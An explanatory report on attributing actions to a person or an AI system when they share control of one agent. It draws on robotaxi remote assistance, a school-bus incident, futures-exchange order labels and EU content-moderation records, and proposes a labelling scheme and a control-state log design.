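# Attributing actions when a person and an AI system share control of one agent

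## How a person and an AI system come to act through one agent

Many machines and services that the public thinks are automatic rely on people some of the time. When a robotaxi's software cannot interpret a road closure, a worker in another city may suggest a different route. In a customer-service chat, a language model may write most of the replies and an employee the rest, all under one name. Outsiders see only a single car or correspondent, so they cannot tell from appearances whether the person or the AI system produced a particular action. The difference can matter a great deal if the car breaks a traffic law or the correspondent promises money. Attribution is the work of determining, after the event, which of them produced the action.

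The field uses its terms loosely, so this section defines a few. An *agent* is the single outward identity through which actions are taken, such as a chat account, a robot, a car or a software account, whoever produces those actions. Computer scientists often call the AI system itself an agent, and some robotaxi companies call their remote workers agents. This report uses the word only for the outward identity, to avoid deciding in advance who acted. An *operator* is a person who can take over, correct or approve the agent's outputs. The *deployer* is the organisation that runs the agent and employs or contracts the operators. *Takeover* is when control passes from the AI system to the operator, and *hand-back* is when it returns. A takeover need not lead to any action. For example, an operator can take control of a robot, look around for a minute and hand it back without moving it.

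For machines that move, *teleoperation* means that a person directly controls the machine from a distance. *Remote assistance* means that a person at a distance gives information or advice to the machine, which continues to control itself.

### Five arrangements

Under *alternating control*, the person and the AI system take turns controlling the agent. For example, an AI system controls a household robot as it clears a table, until a glass rolls under a chair. A human operator then works the robot's arm remotely, retrieves the glass and returns control to the AI system. Only one party produces each movement, so attribution depends mainly on knowing when the operator took over and when they returned control.

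*Advice on request* leaves the AI system in control throughout. Aurora's driverless trucks work this way, as Interiano (2026) explained to a US senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. When a truck meets an unusual road closure, it sends a request, a specialist answers with information or a suggestion, and the driving software acts on the answer only if it can find a safe way to. The truck makes the manoeuvre, but without the advice it might have made a different one or none.

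With *approval before release*, the AI system prepares an action and holds it until a person approves it. Software that pays a small firm's bills might set up a bank transfer and wait for the bookkeeper to click "approve". Some robotaxis use a version of this. According to Motional's letter to the same senator, a vehicle that meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point stops and sends its proposed plan to a remote worker, who approves it or suggests another path. The driving software can still reject the approved plan if something has moved into the way, so the worker's approval is closer to permission than a command.

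*Blended control*, also called shared autonomy, combines human and machine inputs into one action. For example, the rider of a powered wheelchair pushes the joystick towards a doorway, and software adjusts the course slightly to avoid the frame. Both inputs shape the chair's path at the same moment, so a log of who held control at each second would not separate their effects.

In the last arrangement, *AI drafts sent by a person*, the operator performs the final act. For example, a support worker reads a suggested reply, perhaps changes a word, and presses send. The recipient cannot tell whether the worker rewrote the draft or sent it after two seconds.

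One product can use several of these arrangements. Tesla says its remote staff can talk to riders, advise the car, alter its path, nudge it forwards or backwards and, in rare cases, drive it. An investigator who knows only that a car belongs to Tesla's robotaxi service therefore knows little about how a particular movement came about, and has to establish which arrangement applied to each action.

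### Silent to whom

People often call a change of control "silent" without saying who fails to notice it. The word can mean that the people affected see no sign of the change, that the AI system receives no sign of it, or that the record contains none.

The usual concern is about passengers and customers. Markey (2026) asked robotaxi companies, as one of several privacy questions, whether passengers know when a remote operator is engaged, because the operator may be receiving video and sound from the vehicle. Customers in a chat can mistake an AI system for a person or a person for an AI system.

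Cases where nobody tells the AI system that a person has stepped in are less familiar. A language model in a chat produces each reply from a transcript of the conversation so far. If the chat software records an operator's messages in the same way as the model's earlier ones, the model continues from text that it did not generate but that is formatted exactly like its own. By contrast, a robotaxi that has requested advice receives the answer through a separate channel.

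A log doesn't show a change of control if it records the agent's name and its words or movements, but not whether the person or the AI system produced them. The deployer's own staff may then be unable to tell afterwards who was in control.

These conditions do not always occur together. All seven companies that answered Markey said they log remote sessions, and Aurora links each session to the worker's individual user ID, but a driver in the next lane cannot see this information. A chat service could tell the customer that a person has joined but store every message under the same account, without marking who wrote it.

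### The refund chat

A hypothetical case shows the difficulty. A customer writes to an online shop about a desk that arrived damaged. The shop is the deployer, and the chat account is the agent. The customer receives twelve replies, all under the same name and in the same typeface.

| Replies | Who writes them | Promise made to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | AI system | None |
| 5 to 8 | A person employed by the shop | A 30% refund, in reply 7 |
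| 9 to 12 | AI system | A full refund, in reply 10 |

The takeover comes between replies 4 and 5, and the hand-back between replies 8 and 9. The customer sees no change at either point, just one representative who offered 30% and then improved the offer, which is ordinary. People inside the shop see that an employee made a limited promise and software then made a larger one.

The design of the shop's chat service determines whether the AI system could detect that it had not written replies 5 to 8, and whether the shop's records distinguish the two writers. Both points affect what anyone can later establish. The AI system generated the promise in reply 10 from a transcript that included the employee's four messages, so the employee may have influenced the promise without writing it.

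The chat is a case of alternating control, the easiest of the five arrangements to describe. It would be harder to describe if the employee had clicked "approve" on reply 10 before it went out. The AI system would then have written the larger promise and the employee would have approved it, and the dispute might depend on whether the employee had read the reply.

### What seven self-driving companies disclosed

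A US senator's inquiry produced unusually detailed public evidence about shared control of self-driving vehicles. On 3 February 2026 Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat on the Senate's commerce committee, sent 14 questions each to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote staff. The questions covered what the staff may do to a vehicle, where they work, what licences they hold and how the company logs and reviews their involvement. Markey's office sent follow-up questions and published its findings on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026). The findings rest on the companies' answers, so they show what the companies were willing to state but are weaker evidence of what happens in their control rooms.

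Markey asked how many remote sessions occurred per mile or per trip, and in what proportion of them human input altered the vehicle's driving plan. All seven companies declined to give these figures. May Mobility wrote that its rate was changing quickly and that, without a standard measure, the figures could mislead. Nuro withheld operational details, citing security and confidentiality. Tesla left the question out of its reply and appealed to trade secrets in general terms. Motional wrote that unusual static obstacles had accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and now accounted for about 6%, but it did not disclose the total number of interactions.

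May Mobility has a point about comparability, since confirming that a cabin is clean and sending a car around a crash scene might each count as one session. Markey's letter cites a 2021 Reuters report in which a former Waymo operator described disengaging the driving system around 30 times a day, whereas Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles during 2020. Markey called the discrepancy unexplained, but the two figures may well count different things. Still, that is a reason to publish counts with their definitions, and the second half of Markey's question asked for roughly that kind of breakdown.

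Tesla replied that its remote staff may directly control steering, braking and acceleration after exhausting every other intervention, although Markey's letters had assumed that remote staff do not. They can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the system then limits them to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets them move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it, and stressed that staff do not drive the cars in normal operation. However rare, this is teleoperation, and while it lasts a person produces the car's movements.

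Waymo took the opposite position in *Advice, not control* (2026). When a car's software meets something ambiguous, it sends a request to a remote worker, then uses or rejects the answer. Remote staff do not drive the cars or monitor particular cars for trouble. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the software keeps driving throughout. According to Waymo's letter to Markey, the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before any worker replies. Waymo also has a tool that lets specially trained workers prompt a stopped car to move onto the hard shoulder at 2 mph, but the company stated that nobody had used it outside training.

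There is good reason to believe that Waymo's remote workers assist its cars rather than drive them. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which together drove more than four million miles a week. That comes to some 340 miles for every hour of staff time. A person driving non-stop at 30 mph would cover less than a tenth of that distance, so these workers cannot be driving the fleet. The certification company TÜV SÜD also audited the programme in 2025. Its auditors spent several days at a remote-assistance site and examined whether the work met the industry's definition of assistance as opposed to driving. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* describes 70 workers "overseeing" some 3,000 robotaxis. By Waymo's account this is misleading, because nobody oversees a car that has not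 sent a request.

However, the same figures are also consistent with a great deal of advice. Seventy people who each answered one request every 30 seconds could handle about 1.4 million requests a week, or more than three for each of Waymo's 400,000 weekly rides. That is an upper limit, and only the number Waymo withheld could show how far below it the real figure is. Waymo argued that the raw count of requests is not material to judging its software because so many of them have no effect. That is a fair point about the raw count, but the share of requests in which advice changed the car's plan would be material, and Waymo treated that as a trade secret too.

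Markey's other objection was that the difference between operating a vehicle and issuing specific directives to its software "can be difficult to discern". The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), draft rules circulated in January 2026, do distinguish the two. A remote assistant gives a vehicle information or advice, whereas a remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, for example by steering or braking. By Waymo's description, its staff are remote assistants. But a car in full control of itself can still do something because a person gave it bad information, as federal investigators found when a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus. Attribution depends on both who was driving and whose judgement lay behind a particular manoeuvre, and Waymo's position covers only who was driving.

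The inquiry also found that Waymo is the only one of the seven that uses remote staff abroad. About half of them work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. When it published the findings, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he had asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, to investigate and that he was preparing legislation that would include reporting requirements.

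### Who needs attribution

The people affected by an action have the most direct interest in knowing who took it. The customer in the refund chat wants the full refund, and the shop may say that the second promise was a software error. Without knowing who wrote what, the customer cannot judge or contest that claim. The employee also has a stake, because if the shop's records show only one name, a manager could blame the person who wrote reply 7 for reply 10.

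Investigators need attribution because different causes need different fixes. Suppose a robotaxi turns into a closed street. If a remote worker misread the camera picture, the fix may be training or a better display. If the worker gave sound advice and the software carried it out badly, retraining the worker won't help. Courts need attribution too. Suppose an employee and an AI system each make a customer a promise through a shop's agent. A judge might hold the shop to both promises, but still need to know who wrote each one to decide whether the employee exceeded their authority or whether the shop can recover its loss from the software supplier.

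Whether a person or software was in control can determine which rule a regulator applies. The rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), adopted on 28 April, let police issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when an autonomous vehicle commits a moving violation. The January draft tied that notice to a vehicle operating in autonomous mode, so an officer's complaint may raise the question of whether software or a remote driver was driving at the time. The reason for a takeover can matter as much as the takeover itself. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the California DMV objected that general reports of disengagements had included too many routine deactivations. It preferred reports of safety-relevant cases, such as those in which a test driver took over.

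Engineers also need to know which actions came from a person and which from the AI system, and they can get this wrong without anyone complaining. Motional told Markey that driving plans reviewed by its staff can become training data for its software. That is a sensible use of human work, provided that the engineers know which plans a person changed and which a person only approved. Engineers need the same information to measure performance. If the shop files the refund chat as a conversation that its AI system handled alone, the employee's four replies count towards the system's performance. If it then trains a new model on the chat as an example of the old model's work, the 30% offer is recorded as the software's decision.

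## Choosing the categories for who did what

Customers, engineers, investigators and courts want different things from the answer to "who did it?", so a single "who" field cannot serve them all. A deployer therefore has to decide which questions to record separately and how finely to divide the agent's activity.

### Four roles

Suppose the owner of a small firm tells its accounting software to pay every invoice due on Friday. The software prepares the transfers, the bookkeeper approves a £900 transfer to a supplier, and the money leaves the account. One could defensibly say that the owner, the software, the bookkeeper or the firm paid the supplier, because each had a different role.

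The *producer* is whoever determined the final form the action took, such as the words of a message or the angle of a steering wheel. In this case, the producer is the software, which set the amount and the payee. An operator who sends an AI draft unchanged is not a producer, but changing a figure in it would make them a joint producer.

The *initiator* is whoever started the process that led to the action, by giving an instruction, making a request or setting up a trigger in advance. Here the initiator is the owner, who never saw the £900 transfer.

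An *approver* is someone who was shown the specific action before it took effect, could have stopped it, and let it through. This excludes a supervisor who could have blocked a chat message but never had it on screen. A bookkeeper who clicked "approve" without reading still counts, because a log can record that the transfer was on the screen and that the bookkeeper clicked, but not whether they paid attention, although the time between display and click gives some indication.

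The *accountable party* is whoever must answer for the action under a law, a contract or an institution's rules, which in the example is probably the firm. A log can record the other roles (who produced, initiated or approved something) as the action happens, but accountability depends on applying a rule to those facts, and a court may interpret the rule differently years later.

### The unit to label

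These roles apply to an action, so somebody has to decide what counts as one action. The largest candidate is a session, such as a whole customer chat. Smaller candidates are a single message and a *tool call*, a request that an AI system sends to another program, for example to issue a refund. For machines that move, the smallest is the *control tick*, one cycle of the loop in which the machine reads its sensors and sets its motors.

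Labeling whole sessions takes little effort but loses the most information. The refund chat would be labeled "AI with human involvement", which is true but doesn't show who promised what. Labels on each message would show who made the 30% offer and who promised the full refund.

Even a single message can be too large a unit to label. If an employee changes "30%" to "100%" in a forty-word AI draft, the label "both" doesn't show who made the one edit that matters, so the shop needs to keep the draft beside the text it sent. Labeling only messages also leaves out tool calls. An employee might type "I've refunded you" while the AI system makes the call that moves the money. The message and the payment are separate actions by different parties, and a customer who received the message but not the payment will want to know about both.

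For robots and vehicles, the finest possible labels are much finer than the events people dispute. A robot arm whose control loop runs 50 times a second goes through 30,000 ticks in ten minutes, but a complaint will be about something like a broken glass. Labeling each tick would not help with blended control either. Fine labels do have one advantage, which is that an investigator can combine them into coarse ones but cannot split a coarse one. A reasonable compromise is to record control at the finest level at which it can pass between the person and the AI system, and to assign roles to the smallest event that someone might dispute separately, such as a payment or a lane change.

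### Manual or automated: the rule at CME

Futures exchanges have labelled human and machine actions for more than a decade. Since June 2011, CME Group, which runs several of these exchanges, has required every order on Globex, its electronic trading platform, to indicate whether it was manual or automated. CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)* (2012) added the requirement to the exchange's rulebook. The field took two values, Y for manual and N for automated.

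In CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020), an order is manual if an individual enters it directly, typically by keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the trading system passes the whole order to the exchange's matching engine at that moment. An order is automated if a computer generates or routes it "without human intervention". The reference to routing covers trades that a person decides on but software delivers.

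A trader might type an order for 1,000 contracts into a system with an execution algorithm, which is software that manages how and when an order goes to the market. CME Group treats the entries that reach the exchange as automated because the algorithm generates them. The indicator therefore identifies the kind of producer but omits the initiator, the trader, whose decision to buy was the most important choice in this case.

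Some traders combine manual trading with automated spreading, in which software places some of the orders in a trade across related contracts. They must label each order as manual or automated according to its own origin, so one person's orders from a single afternoon can include both.

Each message to Globex also carries an operator ID, a code for the person or team behind it. A group that jointly runs an automated trading system can share a team ID, but only for automated messages. If the system malfunctions and a team member has to enter an order by hand, CME Group's *CME Globex Operator ID Requirements* (2020) requires that person to use an individual ID. A risk manager who steps in manually must do the same. In effect, both the label and the operator ID on the message change when a person takes over.

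An automated order must carry the ID of whoever is monitoring the system at that time, even if a colleague started the system. Each new shift needs a new team ID. Financial responsibility for the system is not enough to list someone as head trader on every shift. Each message shows how it reached the exchange and who was monitoring the system, while other CME rules deal with accountability. JD Supra's *A Timely Reminder from CME Market Regulation* explains that traders and firms are "strictly liable" for their automated systems, whether or not they were careless. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2024) cites the related duty to supervise such systems in a case against a trader who had used one to enter orders for later execution.

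The indicator is useful because trading software can fill it in when an order is entered, without anyone judging how much influence a person had. But it can't record uncertainty. According to CME Group's *Point of Order Origination*, the platform rejects messages with any value other than Y or N, so a firm that has lost track of where an order came from must either guess or not submit the order.

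The Cboe Futures Exchange records the distinction in the ID instead. Trading Technologies' *CFE ATS Operator ID Reporting and Configuration* (2025), a guide from a trading-software vendor, says that users need a separate ID for automated orders and that the exchange rejects any sent without one. A team that monitors a single strategy across different shifts may be able to share one ID, a practice CME forbids. A shared ID shows that software was trading but not who was on duty.

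### Penalties for wrong labels

CME punishes wrong labels, though not heavily. CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2023) announced a $10,000 fine against the broker Interactive Brokers for submitting inaccurate manual indicator values between January and March of that year. The fine also covered operator IDs that each stood for several people and a failure to show that the firm could monitor an automated system at all times, so the penalty for a wrong indicator alone is unclear. CME did not publish how many orders carried the wrong value or whether the firm had mostly labeled automated orders as manual or the reverse.

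Other fines concerned identities that were missing or too broad. DV Trading paid $2,000 because its manual messages lacked the ID of the specific person who entered them, according to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2021) of 26 January. Virtu paid $6,000 for using operator IDs across multiple shifts, according to CME Group's *Notice of Summary Action* (2021) of 6 July. These sums are trivial for trading firms, and CME Group caps its summary fines for inaccurate data at $10,000 per offence for firms and $5,000 for individuals. The US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), told two of the group's exchanges that their minimum fine for audit-trail failures had to be "meaningful" and large enough to deter repeat offenders.

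Penalties for misusing an ID can be larger when supervision also fails. FX News Group's *Trader to pay $100k fine for violations of CME rules* describes charges that a trader let an employee enter orders under the trader's ID and lacked proper policies to stop employees from trading ahead of other orders.

In a 2016 case, a trader in silver futures spent two months using one ID both for an automated system following a set strategy and for manual orders on the opposite side of the market, so nobody could tell the two apart from the ID alone. CME Group's *Notice of Disciplinary Action* (2017) records a $15,000 fine and a suspension of five business days. The trader settled without admitting or denying the findings. CME brought the case under its rule on identities, not its rule on the indicator. The guidance it quoted required separate IDs for a person's manual and automated orders, with an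 exception for automated spreading that remained ancillary to manual trading. The 2020 guidance lets one person use a single ID for both, as long as every message carries the correct indicator. This is the better rule because nobody has to decide whether a trader's automated spreading is ancillary.

### The EU's field for automated decisions

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires a comparable label for decisions about online content. A platform that removes a post or suspends an account must produce a statement of reasons. *Automated Transparency* (2024) describes the further duty to submit these statements without undue delay to the European Commission's database. One field records whether automated means detected the content (yes or no), and another records how far the decision was automated (not, partially or fully). In principle, this improves on CME's indicator because it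 separates finding a post from deciding what to do about it and has a value for mixed cases.

Even so, the early entries were unreliable. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that eight social media platforms submitted during the database's first 100 days, from 25 September 2023, and compared them with the platforms' own transparency reports.

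| Platform | In its own report | In the database |
|---|---|---|
| X | Automated means in 36.5% of actions on content and 74.3% of actions on accounts | No automation in any statement |
| Facebook | 94% of content removals automatic | No fully automated decisions |
| Instagram | 98% of content removals automatic | No fully automated decisions |
| TikTok | 45% of removals automatic, leaving out advertisements | 95% automatic |

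The reports and the database cover periods that only partly overlap, so they should differ somewhat. But gaps this large need another explanation, which probably varies by company.

For Facebook and Instagram, the problem seems to be one of definition. Almost all their statements labeled the decision as partially automated. Meta, which owns both, has said that human reviewers assess the accuracy of its automated systems. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that this may be why Meta avoided the value "fully", but they disagree with that choice because no person took part in the individual removals. The definition of an approver supports their view, because someone who checks a sample of last week's removals has not approved any of them.

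X's entries are harder to excuse. X said in its own report that software sometimes acts on content without review, yet it denied any automation in every statement it submitted. It also dated every decision to the day the content appeared, which would be remarkable if people had done all the work. Pinterest was the most consistent of the eight platforms. Its report distinguished manual, hybrid and automated moderation, so a label may work better when it matches categories a company already uses, though one platform is weak evidence for that.

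*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) blames self-reporting, which lets platforms disclose selectively, and reporting tools that let them comply formally while providing minimal detail. CME's two values are cruder than the EU's three, but CME publishes rulings on specific mixed cases, audits the values and fines firms for errors.

Even an accurate entry would omit who made the decision. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a study of what decision records must preserve, points out that each published statement names the platform and indicates whether the decision was automated, but does not name the role or body that made it. The database has to exclude personal data, which rules out moderators' names but not obviously their job titles.

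### The school bus in Austin

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus showing these signals. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first, and three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote-assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed before a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same, but there was no crash.

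This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. The board was still investigating the probable cause when it published the report on 3 March, and the report does not explain why the worker answered as they did.

If the only choices are "automated" and "manual", the right label for this manoeuvre is "automated", because the driving software controlled the car throughout and nobody in Michigan steered it. But that label would mislead almost anyone who relied on it. An engineer searching the fleet's records for human involvement would miss the incident, and might count it as a failure to recognise a school bus, even though the software had stopped correctly and sent a sensible query. "Manual" would be false and would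 draw attention away from the software's part, which included accepting a one-word answer while the stop arms were still out. Waymo's engineers could have designed it not to. The EU's "partially automated" would at least show that a person was involved, though not how.

To an onlooker, the incident also looks like a known software defect. Waymo had recalled its vehicles in December 2025 because their software could let them pass school buses after initially slowing or stopping, as this car did. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported in November that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was reviewing whether that remedy had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had finished updating the affected vehicles. If remote workers' answers contributed to many of the later incidents,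 an update to the driving software might not have prevented them, but if the January case was rare, the update itself is more likely to be the problem. The regulator cannot use the incident labels to choose between these explanations if every incident is labelled "automated".

The four roles describe the event better, but none of them covers what the worker in Michigan did, which was to supply a false premise that the driving software then acted on. The software initiated the manoeuvre as part of its route and also produced it. The worker was not an approver, because the question was about the bus, not about whether the car should pass it. Motional's remote staff, who approve a proposed path, would count as approvers. The record needs another field for what the producer received from someone else. That field should not be used to label whether the car would have waited without the "No", because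 determining that requires a causal test.

### A recommended label set

Five fields would cover these cases. A deployer would fill them in for each message, payment or manoeuvre.

| Field | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Producer | Who fixed the action's final form | AI system, operator, both, indeterminate |
| Initiator | Who started the process | AI system, operator, customer or passenger, deployer's standing rule, indeterminate |
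| Approver | Who had the action in front of them and let it through | Operator's ID, none, indeterminate |
| Input received | What the producer got from the other party | Link to the answer, draft or messages; none; indeterminate |
| Accountable party | Who must answer for the action | The deployer provisionally, until someone applies the relevant rules |

Forensic investigators may want to grade an AI system's autonomy more finely than this, but the coarser values have the advantage that software can fill in most of them as events happen.

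"None" and "indeterminate" should be separate values, and neither should be recorded as a blank. *Track Agentic Usage in Your Organization*, from the monitoring-software company Datadog, describes an audit trail that can attribute an event to an AI system, name the user who delegated the task, and mark the mode as interactive (the user was present and approved) or autonomous. This is close to recording a producer, an initiator and an approver. But requests typed into one of Datadog's chat panels do not yet carry these fields, and the trail cannot distinguish AI systems built by customers or other companies from ordinary use of the same access keys. A reader who assumed that every unmarked event was a person's work would therefore attribute some of the AI systems' actions to people. Datadog's documentation lists these gaps, which helps, but each event should also carry the warning.

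In the refund chat, the customer initiated every reply by writing in, and the shop is provisionally accountable for all of them. The other fields vary. Suppose the shop's log records the hand-back only to the nearest minute, and reply 9 went out within that minute.

| Reply | Producer | Approver | Input received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (30% refund) | Employee | None | Indeterminate |
| 9 (no promise) | Indeterminate | None | Indeterminate |
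| 10 (full refund) | AI system | None | Replies 5 to 8, in the transcript |

For reply 7, the input is indeterminate because the log doesn't record whether the employee read the AI system's earlier messages before making an offer. For reply 10, the input field links to the employee's messages, but the link doesn't mean that they changed what the model wrote. If the employee had clicked "approve" on reply 10, the approver field would hold the employee's ID and the producer would still be the AI system.

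The AI system did write reply 9, but the record doesn't show that, and a label should be based only on what the record shows. The missing information does little harm here because reply 9 promised nothing. If reply 10 had gone out in the same minute, nobody could have told from the log who promised the full refund.

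## Recording who is in control at each moment

The shop's log did not show whether the employee or the AI system produced reply 9 in the refund chat, because it recorded the time of the hand-back only to the nearest minute. The chat software had this information when it sent the reply, since it had to take the text from one or the other. A control-state record keeps that information by storing a timestamped entry for each change of control and linking every output to the state in force when it was sent.

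### One switch for every output

The deployer first routes every output through a single piece of software, here called the switch. The person and the AI system both send it messages or commands, and it passes on only those from whoever holds control. In the refund chat, the employee's screen and the language model would both send text to the switch, and only the switch would have the password to the chat account.

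This works only if all of the agent's actions pass through the switch. If the employee also has the chat account open in an ordinary browser window, a reply typed there reaches the customer without passing through the switch, and the log shows that the AI system was in control when the reply was sent. Cars have bypasses that engineers cannot sensibly remove, such as a brake pedal within reach of a safety monitor. The pedal then needs a sensor that reports each press to the switch.

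### States and transitions

The deployer then lists the permitted states and the moves between them. A fairly small set will do for alternating control.

| State | Whose output goes through | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|
| AI system in control | AI system's | Takeover pending, safe stop |
| Takeover pending | AI system's | Operator in control, AI system in control, safe stop |
| Operator in control | Operator's | Hand-back pending, safe stop |
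| Hand-back pending | Operator's | AI system in control, operator in control, safe stop |
| Safe stop | The stopping routine's only | Either party in control, after a check |
| Unknown (after a fault) | Possibly either's | Any other state, once the switch confirms it |

In both pending states, whoever had control keeps it until the other party confirms. If the switch cut off the AI system as soon as somebody asked for control, a car could travel for several seconds with nobody steering. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways, likewise requires the system to keep driving after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system begins to stop the car, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request.

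Chats have a milder version of this problem. An employee may click "take over" while the language model is halfway through a reply. The shop can let the reply go out or discard it, as long as the log records which happened.

Requests, grants, refusals, takeovers and hand-backs each need their own entry. A grant is the switch's permission, while a takeover occurs when the operator's outputs start to go through, which may be some seconds later. Refusals are easy to leave out because control stays where it was. Tesla told Markey that its remote staff can take control only at 2 mph or less. If a worker saw a car rolling towards a barrier at 6 mph and requested control, the system would refuse. Without an entry for the refusal, it would look as if the worker had watched and done nothing.

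### What goes into an entry

The log should store both the action the AI system proposed and the action the agent executed, for vehicles and robots as well as for edited drafts. When a robotaxi sends a request for advice, the log can record the car's plan before and after the reply. The company could then calculate how often advice changed the plan.

After an operator takes over, some AI systems continue to calculate what they would do, while others stop. The log should show "not computed" instead of a blank when the system has stopped. Any proposals made after the takeover are weak evidence of what would have happened without it, because the operator helped create the situations the AI system was responding to.

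An entry for reply 10 in the refund chat, with invented times, might look like this.

| Field | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 58 | Exposes missing entries |
| Event | Message released | Separates outputs from requests and changes of control |
| Control state | AI system in control | Shows whose output the switch was passing on |
| Last change of control | Entry 51: hand-back at 14:06:52.3 | Lets a reader check the state |
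| Proposed action | Text offering a full refund | Preserves the AI system's version |
| Executed action | Same text | Would reveal an edit |
| Approver | None | Distinguishes no approval from a missing record |
| Input received | Replies 5 to 8 | Links to what the model had in its transcript |
| Time proposed | 14:08:20.1 | Shows any delay before release |
| Time executed | 14:08:21.0 | Places the message in the conversation |
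| Clock error | Less than 0.1 s | Limits what a reader can infer from close timings |
| Software version | Model and switch versions | Allows engineers to repeat the conditions |

If reply 9 went out at 14:06:58, this log resolves the earlier uncertainty, since the hand-back came almost six seconds before it.

The party in control and the party that wrote a message can differ, as when an employee in control sends an AI draft unchanged. Software should therefore fill in the producer field by checking the control state and comparing the proposed text with the text that was sent. The log also needs to identify the employee reliably and be protected from later changes, and each of these requires its own method.

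### Delay between command and movement

A command to a distant vehicle needs more than the single timestamp that is enough for a chat message. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked the seven self-driving companies how long information takes to travel one way between a vehicle and its remote staff.

| Company | Average one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
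| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | No figure published |
| Waymo, staff abroad | 250 ms | No figure published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | No figure published |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to worker, 80 ms back | No figure published |
| Zoox | No figure published | 333 ms |
| Aurora, Tesla | None given | None given |

Research cited in the findings suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. According to the findings, nobody has established an equivalent limit for remote assistance, where a stale answer may matter less because the car can wait or reject it.

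The driving limit matters most for Tesla, which supplied no latency figure, but Waymo's 250 milliseconds can stand in for it. A car moving at 9 mph covers about four metres a second, so it travels about one metre after a remote driver presses the brake before the command arrives. If the log contains only the command time, an investigator may think that the car failed to respond to the brake for a metre. If it contains only the execution time, the driver seems to have reacted a quarter of a second later than they did.

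The camera picture is delayed too, and if it also takes 250 milliseconds to arrive, the car is already a metre closer to the obstacle than it appears on the driver's screen. In total, the car travels two metres between capturing the picture that prompts the driver to brake and responding to the command, not counting the driver's reaction time. A log for remote driving should therefore record when the camera captured the picture on the screen, when the driver gave the command and when the car carried it out.

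### The events that UN Regulation 157 requires

Car regulators already require by law a log of who is in control. Regulation 157 entered into force on 22 January 2021, and United Nations (2020) treaty records list 57 parties to it. Every car approved under it must have a "data storage system for automated driving", which records each of the following events.

| Event | Detail recorded |
|---|---|
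| System switched on | Time of activation |
| System switched off | Whether the driver used the off control, steered, or overrode the system with the accelerator or brake while holding the wheel |
| Request for the driver to take over | Planned event, unplanned event, unavailable driver, absent or unbelted driver, system failure, or the driver's use of the brake, accelerator or indicator |
| Driver's input reduced or suppressed | That it happened |
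| Emergency manoeuvre | Start and end |
| Manoeuvre to bring the car to a safe halt | That the system began it |
| Collision, or trigger of the separate crash recorder | That it happened |
| Severe failure | Whether in the automated system or the vehicle |
| Lane changes and deliberate lane crossings | Start, end and abandoned changes, with some entries needed only shortly before an emergency, collision or override |

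Each entry includes the date and the time in hours, minutes and seconds, accurate to within one second. Several entries may have the same time if the recorder preserves their order. Investigators must also be able to identify the software version in use.

Two of the recorder's features are worth copying in systems other than cars. It records why control changed as well as the change itself, so an investigator can distinguish a driver who grabbed the wheel from one who took it in response to a takeover request. It also records when the system suppresses the driver's input, which can happen if that input would make an imminent collision more likely. A driver whose steering was suppressed would then have evidence of it.

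The timing is less precise. At 130 km/h, the highest speed in the regulation, a car covers 36 metres in a second. The order of entries may still show whether the driver took over before a collision, but it can't show whether they had time to do anything useful. The recorder's purpose partly explains this. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the UN working group wanted the data mainly to monitor safety and identify when the automated system was in control, though it accepted that people might also use the data to settle liability.

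Access also varies by country. The carmakers' association OICA complained in *National/Regional DSSAD requirements and need for harmonization* (2022) that the regulation had no common rules for retrieving the data and that some countries wanted extra items such as location.

Regulation 157 assumes a driver is in the car, and none of its reasons for switching the system off covers a person taking over from an office. In a car without a driver, the automated system's own data may be the only record of a collision. SAE's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), an engineering standard, gives this as the reason for agreeing on a common data format.

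### What the 2026 rules add, and leave undefined

A broader UN regulation on automated driving passed its main vote in June 2026. UN News (2026) reported that the regulation requires a recorder for safety-relevant data, audited safety management and continuous monitoring of vehicles in use. The regulation is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July. It will be adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object, so it cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

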